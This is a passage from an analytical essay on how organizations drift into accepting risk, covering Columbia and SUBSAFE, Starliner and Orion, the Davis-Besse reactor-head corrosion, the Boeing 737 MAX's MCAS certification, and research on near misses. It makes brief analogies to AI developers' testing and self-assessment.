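Ham had also said that there was little anyone could do about damage in orbit. NASA studied this after the accident at the Board's request and found that a rescue by Atlantis, already in preparation for its next flight, would have been difficult but feasible if managers had discovered the hole early enough.

### The Navy's answer

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered NASA's management practices as much a cause of the accident as the foam. It traced the organizational causes to the compromises made to win approval for the shuttle and the years of tight budgets and schedule pressure that followed. It criticized the shuttle program for relying on past success instead of testing to find out why parts did not meet their requirements. It also warned that replacing the people involved would not solve the problem.

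The Board looked to the US Navy for examples of better practice. The submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard, and the Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a program to ensure that submarines keep water out and can surface if they flood. Walsh (2023) reported for public radio that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to accidents before Thresher but has lost only one since, in 1968, and that submarine had not been through SUBSAFE. Some of this improvement must come from better submarines, since the earlier losses include much more primitive boats.

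SUBSAFE separates responsibility for a submarine's schedule from responsibility for its safety requirements. Duryea's Navy presentation, *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, shows certification divided among the program manager, an independent technical authority and an independent safety and quality authority. Sullivan (2003), a rear admiral, told Congress that his office was the authority for the program's technical requirements. A program manager who is running late therefore cannot relax those requirements alone. Duryea gives cost and schedule pressure as a reason for spending so much on checks, and adds that an honest mistake can be just as deadly as malpractice.

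The Board also praised Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion program. Its managers had to seek out minority opinions, and when nobody disagreed, they had to examine the proposal critically themselves. Naval Reactors had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its people.

NASA was studying these methods while it cleared its shuttles to fly despite foam losses. A team examined SUBSAFE from July to December 2002, according to NASA's *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003). The team completed NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) on 20 December, 27 days before Columbia's launch.

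The Board's main organizational proposal was an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this system, the managers who needed the November 2002 launch could not have decided on their own that the October foam loss was not an anomaly.

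Independence alone might not have been enough. O'Connor worked outside the shuttle program. In October he questioned the argument for flying but accepted it with a change of label. The misleading 99 percent estimate came from the headquarters safety office. When a colleague raised the request for pictures in January, O'Connor deferred to the shuttle managers. An independent reviewer must also have the technical knowledge to challenge a program's case and be willing to stop a launch.

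### Whether the reforms held

NASA set up a technical authority outside the shuttle program before flights resumed in July 2005. On that first flight the tank shed another large piece of foam, which missed the orbiter, and NASA stopped launching for almost a year. In June 2006 O'Connor and the agency's chief engineer recommended against the next launch because of the foam still on other parts of the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter at the space station if they found serious damage. The technical authority did not make the final decision, but its objection reached the person who did.

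The next major test was Starliner, a Boeing capsule that carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024. The capsule temporarily lost the ability to manoeuvre on its approach, according to ARY News' *Boeing Starliner test flight labeled top-level mishap by NASA* (2026). NASA studied the flight data, ran ground tests and decided to bring the capsule back without its crew. It landed safely that September, and the astronauts came home in another spacecraft the following March.

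With Starliner in 2024, NASA reversed the burden of proof it had applied to Columbia. Engineers could not reliably predict how the capsule's thrusters would behave during the return, and managers treated this uncertainty as a reason not to bring the crew home in it. Having another spacecraft available made that decision easier.

The decision to launch Starliner with a crew looks more like the old pattern. NASA commissioned an independent investigation in February 2025 and released the report a year later. The investigators blamed the agency's leadership and culture as well as the hardware, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, acknowledged that Starliner's uncrewed flights had problems too. In a statement published in Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*, he said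 that although Boeing had built Starliner, "NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space."

NASA also classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) noted that Challenger and Columbia were in the same category. The comparison exaggerates what happened, because the category covers financial losses as well as deaths. NASA also took well over a year to apply the classification. Still, it did not treat the survival of both astronauts and the capsule's intact landing as evidence that the flight had been safe enough. In October 2002, by contrast, its managers had declined to record a foam strike even as an anomaly.

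NASA had to decide whether to fly a crew in Orion, its capsule for flights around the Moon, after charred material unexpectedly broke away from the heat shield in more than 100 places on an uncrewed test in 2022. NASA investigated for about two years, reproduced the damage on the ground, and concluded that trapped gas had cracked the material. For the first crewed flight, it kept the shield design but changed the re-entry path to reduce the cracking.

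Like the foam decisions, the Orion decision meant flying with damage that the designers had not intended. But NASA looked for the cause before putting a crew behind the shield, and changed the flight to address what it found. In 2002 it had postponed looking for the cause until after two more crews had flown. For Orion, the risk is drift on later flights, if engineers start comparing new damage with the 2022 damage instead of with what the shield's designers expected.

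## Davis-Besse: a reactor inspection deferred

American nuclear plants have an outside regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order a plant to shut down, whereas NASA both ran the shuttle and decided when it was safe to fly. In November 2001, NRC staff drafted a shutdown order for Davis-Besse, a reactor on Lake Erie in Ohio, because its owner, FirstEnergy, would not shut it down for an inspection by the end of the year. The NRC agreed to wait until 16 February 2002. In early March, workers at the plant found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel.

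### How a small leak ate through steel

The fuel at Davis-Besse sat in a steel vessel full of hot water under high pressure. The water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but corrodes carbon steel. A carbon steel lid six inches thick, called the head, closed the vessel, and 69 metal tubes, or nozzles, passed through it to guide the control rods. A thin stainless steel lining protected the inside of the head, but the outside had none because the water was never supposed to reach it.

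The nozzles' alloy was prone to cracking. Water that leaks through a crack usually flashes into steam and leaves dry, harmless crystals of boric acid. But if some of the water stays liquid, the acid becomes more concentrated as the water evaporates. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, cites an industry study that found concentrated boric acid could eat through up to four inches of steel a year. At Davis-Besse, wet acid evidently collected under a crust of old crystals on top of the head. It dissolved all six inches of carbon steel over an area about five inches across, leaving only the lining, which was about a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold back the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

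FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute. NRC rules allowed up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources, but none through the vessel or its nozzles. Operators who found a vessel or nozzle leak had to shut down the reactor within 36 hours. Zero leakage is therefore the standard for judging what followed, though nobody could confirm a leak this small without stopping the reactor to look.

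### Warning signs become maintenance

Until mid-1998 the plant's unidentified leakage was about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. It then rose to as much as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty valve. After FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, leakage settled between 0.15 and 0.25, at least two and a half times its old level. NRC inspectors still called the repair effective, and took reassurance from the official limit of one gallon a minute. They would have done better to compare the leakage with the plant's own earlier levels. The shuttle's engineers had made a different mistake, which was to compare new damage with recent damage.

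Boric acid also collected in the reactor building's air coolers. They had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but workers cleaned boric acid out of them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. GAO found that FirstEnergy had made this a routine maintenance task, much as NASA had done with foam damage. The filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but boric acid clogged the monitors hundreds of times from 1998 to 2002. By 1999 the filters were also collecting rust, a sign that steel was corroding somewhere. NRC inspectors noted FirstEnergy's efforts to find the cause and described the problem as a "distraction to plant personnel."

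The head was hard to see because workers had to inspect and clean it through small openings in the structure above. For over a decade FirstEnergy put off enlarging them, mainly because of the cost. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Ideastream (2002), an Ohio public broadcaster, that by 1998 the crystals on the head were too thick for workers to see the metal. An NRC official described staff breaking deposits off with crowbars. They still left some behind at successive refuelling stops because the restart schedule limited their time. In 2000 FirstEnergy recorded the head as clean when it was not.

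A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of the NRC's two resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the head that year. The inspector did not remember them, but said he would not have thought them important anyway. The resident inspectors knew about the leakage, the clogged filters and the rust, but not what these signs might mean together, and specialists who might have known did not hear about them. This was structural secrecy, in Vaughan's sense. A new NRC inspection system made it worse in 2000 by keeping issues considered minor out of inspection reports. Davis-Besse received only the best safety ratings under that system until workers found the hole.

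### From 31 December to 16 February

Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators found cracked nozzles at four other reactors. In two of them, both at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, some cracks ran around the nozzle instead of along it. A crack around the nozzle could cut it free, and the pressure would then shoot it out of the head and let the cooling water escape.

On 3 August the NRC wrote to all 69 plants of this type and asked the twelve at greatest risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The NRC's Inspector General (2002) found in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* that the staff had chosen the date for practical reasons. The deadline gave plants five months to schedule a shutdown and book scarce inspectors and equipment.

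FirstEnergy replied in September that it would inspect at its next refuelling shutdown, on 30 March 2002. It cited earlier inspections, but its photographs of the head were too poor to persuade the NRC. It also argued that an extra shutdown would be expensive, might strain the region's winter electricity supply and would expose inspectors to more radiation.

By mid-November, Davis-Besse was the only one of the twelve without an agreed date. The NRC had given one other plant 19 extra days, as credit for time spent shut down earlier in the year. All six reactors of the same make as Davis-Besse had turned out to have cracks, and the NRC told FirstEnergy that its reactor probably had them too. On 21 November the commissioners received the draft order to shut down by 31 December. In a covering memo, the head of the NRC's reactor office called running past that date without an inspection "unacceptable."

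The commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be safe on 31 December and unsafe the next day. The staff had no good answer, but they did not need one because the same objection could be made to any deadline. Their case for the order was that nobody could vouch for the nozzles until someone had inspected them. The Inspector General thought the staff lost sight of this while trying to defend the date.

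On 27 November a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the draft order and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. That afternoon FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, inspect every nozzle, and run the reactor's water 7°F cooler to slow any cracking. It also offered to keep its backup systems ready and assign an operator to start emergency cooling. The new date was a little over halfway between the two sides' original positions, and was the earliest that FirstEnergy could get new fuel.

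The next day, at a public meeting, FirstEnergy presented its own estimate that one to nine nozzles were already leaking. Even one leaking nozzle would have broken the rule of zero leakage. Afterwards, 12 to 16 NRC staff met privately and voted twice. They first voted on whether to accept FirstEnergy's offer or issue the order, and three people chose the order. For the second vote, the manager running the meeting asked whether anyone expected a nozzle to fly out, or some other serious accident, before 16 February, and nobody did.

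The second question shifted the burden of proof from FirstEnergy, which had needed to justify an exception, to its opponents, who now had to predict an accident within about eleven weeks. The head of the reactor office spoke to the three dissenters, who said they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection. He accepted the offer on 29 November.

On 30 November the staff told the commissioners' assistants that the plan did not explicitly meet four of the NRC's five safety principles. The agency promised FirstEnergy a written explanation of its decision but took a year to send it. By then, staff counted four of the principles as met and the fifth, monitoring, as irrelevant to such a short delay.

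Each change of date came with a reason, and most of the reasons are on file. But the Inspector General found no staff analysis from 2001 of why FirstEnergy's concessions made the delay safe, and no list of who had attended the meeting. One NRC official told GAO that the concessions were "window dressing", because a small drop in temperature would hardly slow the cracks in seven weeks. The staff thought the concession to provide an operator mattered more, but learned after accepting the deal that the operator would also have other duties.

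### Cost and the standard of proof

The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had agreed to the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" was one of the NRC's official goals, and the head of the reactor office said it was right to consider a company's business case as long as the plant stayed safe. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected the finding on behalf of all the commissioners. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003), he argued that the staff had agreed to the delay only after concluding unanimously that it raised no significant safety concern.

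GAO found no records that settled the question. But the unanimous vote came after the NRC had invited and received an offer, and FirstEnergy had picked the date to suit its fuel deliveries. The Inspector General's account fits this sequence better, though it does not show that anyone knowingly traded safety for money.

The NRC was already more independent than the technical authority proposed for NASA after Columbia, and it had legal authority. It still took on some of FirstEnergy's production pressure because of a goal it had set for itself.

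The Inspector General also found that the NRC seemed to have informally adopted an unreasonable standard of proof. By law it could act when it lacked "reasonable assurance" that a plant was safe, yet many of its staff were unwilling to act without absolute proof of a violation. GAO called this a Catch-22, because only a shutdown could produce the proof. The NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep. One official said the agency wanted to be sure of winning any legal challenge. It had little reason to worry about one in this case, because FirstEnergy's president had already told the head of the reactor office that, if the staff remained unconvinced, a phone call would be enough for the company to shut the plant down voluntarily.

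Meserve replied that the NRC did not require absolute proof and would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to justify a later date. His reply describes the agency's policy but does not contradict what the staff said about their own reluctance. He conceded that the staff should have documented the decision sooner.

Meserve had a stronger argument about the nozzles. The February inspection found cracks within the range the staff had predicted, and he called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to condemn their judgement because of corrosion they hadn't known about. The staff deserve credit for that prediction. But they had asked for the inspection because nobody knew the nozzles' condition, and people who inspect a neglected part closely may find a problem they weren't looking for.

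### How close the reactor came

The staff estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would break off and let the cooling water escape, and about a 1 in 370 chance that such a break would damage the reactor core. Multiplying these gives an added risk of about 54 in a million per year. Over seven weeks, or 0.13 of a year, the added risk is 7 in a million, which the staff rounded to 5.

NRC guidelines generally ruled out changes to a plant that added 10 in a million per year or more to its risk. GAO compared this limit with the figure of 54 and concluded that the risk was too high. The NRC (2004) replied that it had never considered letting the plant run for another year, and that the right figure was 5 in a million. A shorter delay does carry less risk, but GAO pointed to separate guidance for temporarily relaxing a plant's operating rules, under which anything above 0.5 in a million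 was unacceptable.

The estimate was also less reliable than either side's comparison suggests. The staff first calculated the chance of losing a nozzle as about 1 in 30 per year, then lowered it to 1 in 50 as a "best estimate." Without that reduction and the later rounding, the same arithmetic gives about 12 in a million, just over the limit the NRC said it had met. The staff's starting figure was still about ten times as pessimistic as FirstEnergy's, but they did not estimate the uncertainty in the result, and they left out corrosion.

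The NRC said it had understood that FirstEnergy had tried to clean the head, and that leaks at similar reactors had left only small amounts of dry crystals. NRC staff made their own assessment, whereas the regulator of the Boeing 737 MAX delegated much of the certification work to the manufacturer. But NRC staff relied on FirstEnergy for information about the head's condition, and an NRC task force later found evidence inconsistent with the company's 2001 answers.

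In May 2004 the NRC estimated that the damaged head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months after the February shutdown, though it warned that the figures were very uncertain. At the lower estimate, the head could have failed in mid-April 2002, little more than two weeks after the date FirstEnergy had originally wanted.

If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling. An NRC spokesman told Ideastream that the emergency systems could have coped but would have faced "a significant challenge", while Lochbaum doubted that they would have worked. Engineers later identified possible faults in the high-pressure pumps and in the sump that collects spilled water for reuse. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) combined these faults with the damage to the head and put the added chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000. That is six times the level at which the NRC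 calls an event a significant precursor of an accident. It is also 1,200 times the estimate behind the deferral, though the two are not directly comparable because the later figure covers a whole year and includes the faulty emergency equipment.

The deferral probably did not cause the hole. NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, and the agency says an inspection on 31 December would have found the same damage. But in 2007 the NRC learned of a study that FirstEnergy had commissioned for an insurance dispute. It concluded that the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks. The rust on the filters in 1999 suggests a slower process, and FirstEnergy had money at stake in the dispute. If the study is right, some or most of the hole may have formed in the seven weeks after the original deadline.

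GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant. The NRC refused, saying that its existing rules covered the vast majority of situations and that its most senior managers should decide the rest.

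## Boeing 737 MAX: a system that outgrew its safety assessment

Unlike the NRC, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners as safe to fly, left most of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. It certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, and on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. In both cases, false readings from one sensor had triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

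The fullest account of that software is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan," according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The committee's report quotes Boeing's emails and test records at length, and these are more useful than its harsher conclusions.

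### Why Boeing added MCAS

Boeing built the MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. It fitted larger engines to the 737, a design the FAA had first certified in 1967. The engines' size and position changed how the aircraft handled close to a stall, when the nose is so high that the wings start to lose lift. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. If a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

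Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In a 2011 contract, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had orders and options for nearly 400 MAX aircraft. In May 2013 Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, listed MCAS among the changes that might lead to more training.

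Boeing required that MCAS not have "any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" or interfere with recovery from a dive.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing had already put a version of MCAS on an Air Force refuelling tanker. That version could move the stabilizer only once per activation, used at least two sensors, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick. On the MAX, MCAS could activate repeatedly and relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. Pilots had to cut electrical power to the stabilizer to stop it.

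Boeing originally designed MCAS to operate only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline passengers would seldom experience. The system would activate only when the aircraft had both a high angle of attack and a high G-force, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2012 Boeing tested accidental activation in a simulator. One test pilot responded in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the outcome "catastrophic."

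An engineer then asked whether Boeing should rate this failure "hazardous," on the assumption that pilots who knew about the system would react quickly, or "catastrophic," on the assumption that some would not. Boeing chose "hazardous." The choice mattered because, under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, and a single sensor could trigger MCAS.

In early 2016 test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March Boeing's managers approved an expanded MCAS that worked at low speeds and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, more than four times the old limit. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had also dropped the G-force condition, leaving the angle sensor as the main trigger. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced how Boeing handled the assessments:

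| Date | Change or warning | What happened to the safety assessment |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Simulator tests of mistaken activation | Boeing rated the failure hazardous, assuming trained pilots |
| December 2015 | A Boeing engineer asks whether one failed sensor could trigger MCAS | Boeing kept the single-sensor design |
| March 2016 | MCAS extended to low speed; limit raised to 2.5 degrees | Boeing updated its internal requirements sheet, but did not redo its failure analyses or update the preliminary safety assessment |
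| June 2016 | MCAS repeatedly counters a test pilot | Engineers decided against a redesign to address sensor failures; their reasoning stayed out of the formal certification records |
| November 2016 to January 2017 | Boeing submits safety analyses covering MCAS | The FAA handed final approval back to Boeing |

The March 2016 requirements sheet recorded the new limit, but its passage on pilots' reaction times barely changed. Boeing relied on an old assessment for a changed system, much as an AI developer might rely on an earlier model's tests when releasing a new version.

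Barkett and colleagues write that each change to MCAS came with an assessment that it was acceptable. This is true only if an opinion given in an email or a meeting counts as an assessment. In June 2016 an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up with the stabilizer badly out of position.

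Boeing also expected pilots to recognize a mistaken activation as a runaway stabilizer, a known fault with an established procedure. But a failed sensor also set off several unrelated warnings, and Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all of them at once. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. Investigators found in a simulator that two activations were enough to make the control column too heavy to move if the pilot did nothing to counter them.

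### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA lets some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, check on its behalf that a design meets its rules. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept the authority to approve the main safety analyses that covered MCAS but eventually delegated that too. In January 2017, it returned one of these analyses for corrections and at the same time left final approval to Boeing.

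These representatives worked for Boeing, whose designs they were checking. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure." At least four representatives knew about the test pilot's slow reaction, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. The representative who asked about the single sensor in 2015 did not take his concerns to the FAA. Barkett and colleagues compare this arrangement to AI developers judging their own compliance, though Boeing at least had a regulator that could take back the checking it had delegated.

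The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, citing a case about lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. Many of the experts did not know enough about MCAS to object. The Inspector General of the Department of Transportation found that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the 2016 change. But certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not, according to Courthouse News. The FAA did not do its own detailed analysis of MCAS until January 2019, after the Lion Air crash, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

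Teal approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. No engineers reported directly to him. Others at Boeing knew all three facts, so this was another case of structural secrecy.

### The decision to keep flying

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. But the captain did not record this step in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

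On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive to MAX operators. It warned that the aircraft could dive and hit the ground, and directed crews to existing procedures, according to a House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure hearing memo (2019). FAA staff had named MCAS in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines three days after the directive, once they had asked about it.

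In December the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Between the crashes, it repeatedly justified this by saying it lacked the data to support a grounding.

The estimate covered decades of flying, so the risk during a few months of repair work was much smaller. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 30 years, the chance of at least one in any three months would be about 12 percent, and lower while the fleet was still small. As at Davis-Besse, a short delay made the risk look more acceptable, but the FAA was assessing an aircraft type that had already crashed once, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

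In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that engineers had not redone the failure analyses after the 2016 redesign. FAA staff nevertheless concluded in a draft review in February 2019 that Boeing had not broken any rules. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee in December 2019 that he was not familiar with the details of the 15-crash estimate.

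### Drift or concealment

The best evidence for normalization of deviance is Boeing's handling of the June 2016 warnings. Engineers noticed a possible danger, discussed it and decided it was acceptable, apparently in good faith. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in FAA guidance and procedures had led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, the committee's senior Republicans likewise said that officials had followed the process of the time but relied on assumptions that now needed re-examination.

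The MAX differs from the shuttle, however, because Boeing expanded MCAS in one large step rather than gradually accepting worse damage from one flight to the next. The expansion came before the aircraft had carried any passengers, so a string of safe flights cannot explain why engineers accepted the design.

Other evidence points to concealment. In June 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact." They decided to use the name MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to the 737's existing Speed Trim System. An authorized representative agreed. On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let the company remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign.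 Boeing had based its hazard rating on trained pilots, most of whom would now not know that MCAS existed.

Boeing also failed to submit certification documents describing the changes to MCAS, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Its handling of a separate cockpit alert is even harder to explain as drift. The alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX aircraft. Boeing learned this in August 2017 and decided to postpone the repair until 2020. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year later it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked.

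Boeing has a partial defence on MCAS. The system was technically an extension of Speed Trim, and Insurance Journal (2020) reports that Boeing mentioned it to the FAA in 2012 and 2013, though without much emphasis. Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA about the low-speed version many times, and FAA flight-test staff did know about it. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he wrote his email, and said it was hard to know whether Boeing had meant to deceive anyone.

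In November 2016, after seeing MCAS operate at low speed in a simulator, Forkner told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. But a jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

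Drift is therefore a reasonable explanation for why the engineers did not reassess MCAS, but it does not explain why Boeing kept information from pilots and regulators. Avoiding simulator training was a commercial goal that Boeing set openly and rewarded. This gave even employees who thought the system was safe a reason to play down MCAS.

### After the door-plug failure

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after take-off, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing workers removed the panel during repairs and that it left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. In June 2025 the board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of the workers who removed parts. It also criticized the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix repeated and systemic problems with that process.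 The failure began in the factory, so it is weak evidence about whether Boeing now reassesses designs after changing them, and it looks more like Snook's practical drift.

After the crashes, Congress ordered an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024 the panel reported a disconnect between senior managers and other employees. Boeing had reorganized the unit that acts for the FAA, which left managers fewer opportunities to interfere with its staff, but the panel warned that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs. In May 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the 2021 settlement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. A judge dismissed the criminal case in November 2025 at the department's request.

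In 2019, the FAA took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025, it began sharing that job with Boeing again, with each doing it in alternate weeks.

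## How drift can be told from justified revision

Investigators examined the decisions behind Challenger, Columbia, Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX because something had gone badly wrong, and they worked backwards from the damage, looking for points where someone could have prevented it. Cases chosen this way cannot show how often organizations are right to relax a limit.

### Near misses that nobody counts

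*Interpreting Near Misses*, by the risk communication consultant Sandman (2014), illustrates the problem with a storage tank that has just exploded. Experts search the tank's history for near misses and almost always find some, but they do not search the histories of the tanks that are still standing. Unless the exploded tank had more near misses than the others, those incidents were poor warnings, however obvious they look afterwards. Likewise, the O-rings may stand out from the shuttle's other known problems mainly because they failed.

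Sandman also argues that taking comfort from near misses can be rational. Someone who knows what share of them end in accidents should worry when they become more frequent. But someone who doesn't know the share learns a little each time one ends harmlessly, and after hundreds of these may reasonably conclude that the other protections work. He adds that safety professionals are prone to the opposite mistake of thinking that a run of near misses makes an accident "overdue."

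Some warnings in the accident record were clear without hindsight. Leon Ray called the booster joint unacceptable in 1977, more than eight years before it destroyed Challenger. Selection is a harder problem than hindsight, because nobody has counted how many other NASA engineers wrote equally worried memos about parts that never failed.

### What 24 safe flights can prove

The shuttle's managers could justifiably take some comfort from its 24 safe flights, but at 95 percent confidence those flights rule out only failure rates above about 12 percent per flight. This calculation assumes that every flight has the same chance, p, of ending in disaster and that one flight does not affect the next. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)²⁴, which equals 5 percent when p is about 0.117. For long runs, dividing 3 by the number of successes gives nearly the same upper limit.

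| Run of successes | Length | Highest failure rate compatible with it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle flights that survived damage to a field joint | 7 | 35% |
| All shuttle flights before Challenger | 24 | 12% |
| Flights cited in October 2002 to show that foam was safe | 112 | 2.6% |
| Run needed to support a claim of 1 in 100 | 299 | 1% |
| Run needed to support NASA managers' 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 0.001% |

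The first row matters most for the O-rings, because flights with undamaged joints could not show whether a damaged joint would hold. Seven flights with damaged joints had survived, but that record was still compatible with losing a third of all such flights.

These percentages are upper limits, and the true risks may have been much lower. Engineers also had test results. But the calculation applies only if the next flight resembles the earlier ones, and no shuttle had launched with joints as cold as Challenger's.

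### Comfort from luck

People seem to take more comfort from near misses than this arithmetic justifies. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested this with students and with NASA employees and contractors. Each participant rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which chance prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager whose mission failed.

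In a second set of studies, participants chose between safer and riskier options themselves. The supplement to Dillon and Tinsley shows the screens on which they ran an operation day by day, with estimates of possible wheel damage. In one experiment, both groups received the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more readily because the danger felt smaller to them.

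Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants were simply learning from the near misses, as Sandman says a reasonable person might. The results suggested they were not, because they felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

Coin tosses provide a cleaner test because past tosses contain no information about the next one. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (2025), participants predicted five tosses and then, in three of the five experiments, chose a bet on their next five predictions. The safest bet paid a guaranteed 25 cents. The others paid 50 cents for at least one correct prediction, and the payout doubled with each additional correct prediction required, up to $8 for all five. Betting on at least three correct, which pays $2 half the time, has the highest average payout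 regardless of earlier luck. Yet participants who had been lucky took bigger risks. Four of the five experiments detected this effect, and the one that didn't used a cruder measure of risk-taking.

How people hear about a near miss also matters. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) asked why people prepare badly even for familiar hazards such as hurricanes. According to Sandman's summary of this line of research, people take fewer precautions when a near miss looks like proof of good defences than if they had never heard of it, and about as many when it looks like luck. This suggests that publicizing close calls may not make an organization more careful.

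Individuals with little at stake made these choices, and no review board had to approve them. Records from real missions suggest that management also matters. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of in-flight anomalies on NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA recognized more of these anomalies as near misses when its leaders emphasized a project's significance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. A drop in reported near misses can therefore mean either that an organization has become safer or that its staff have stopped noticing them.

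### The Bedford crash and the crews who did not crash

On 31 May 2014 a Gulfstream business jet ran off the end of the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire, killing all seven people on board. In *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilots had left on the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked. They would have discovered this if they had moved the controls through their full range before take-off, as the manufacturer required. The aircraft's recorder showed that they had not completed this check before 98 percent of their previous 175 take-offs.

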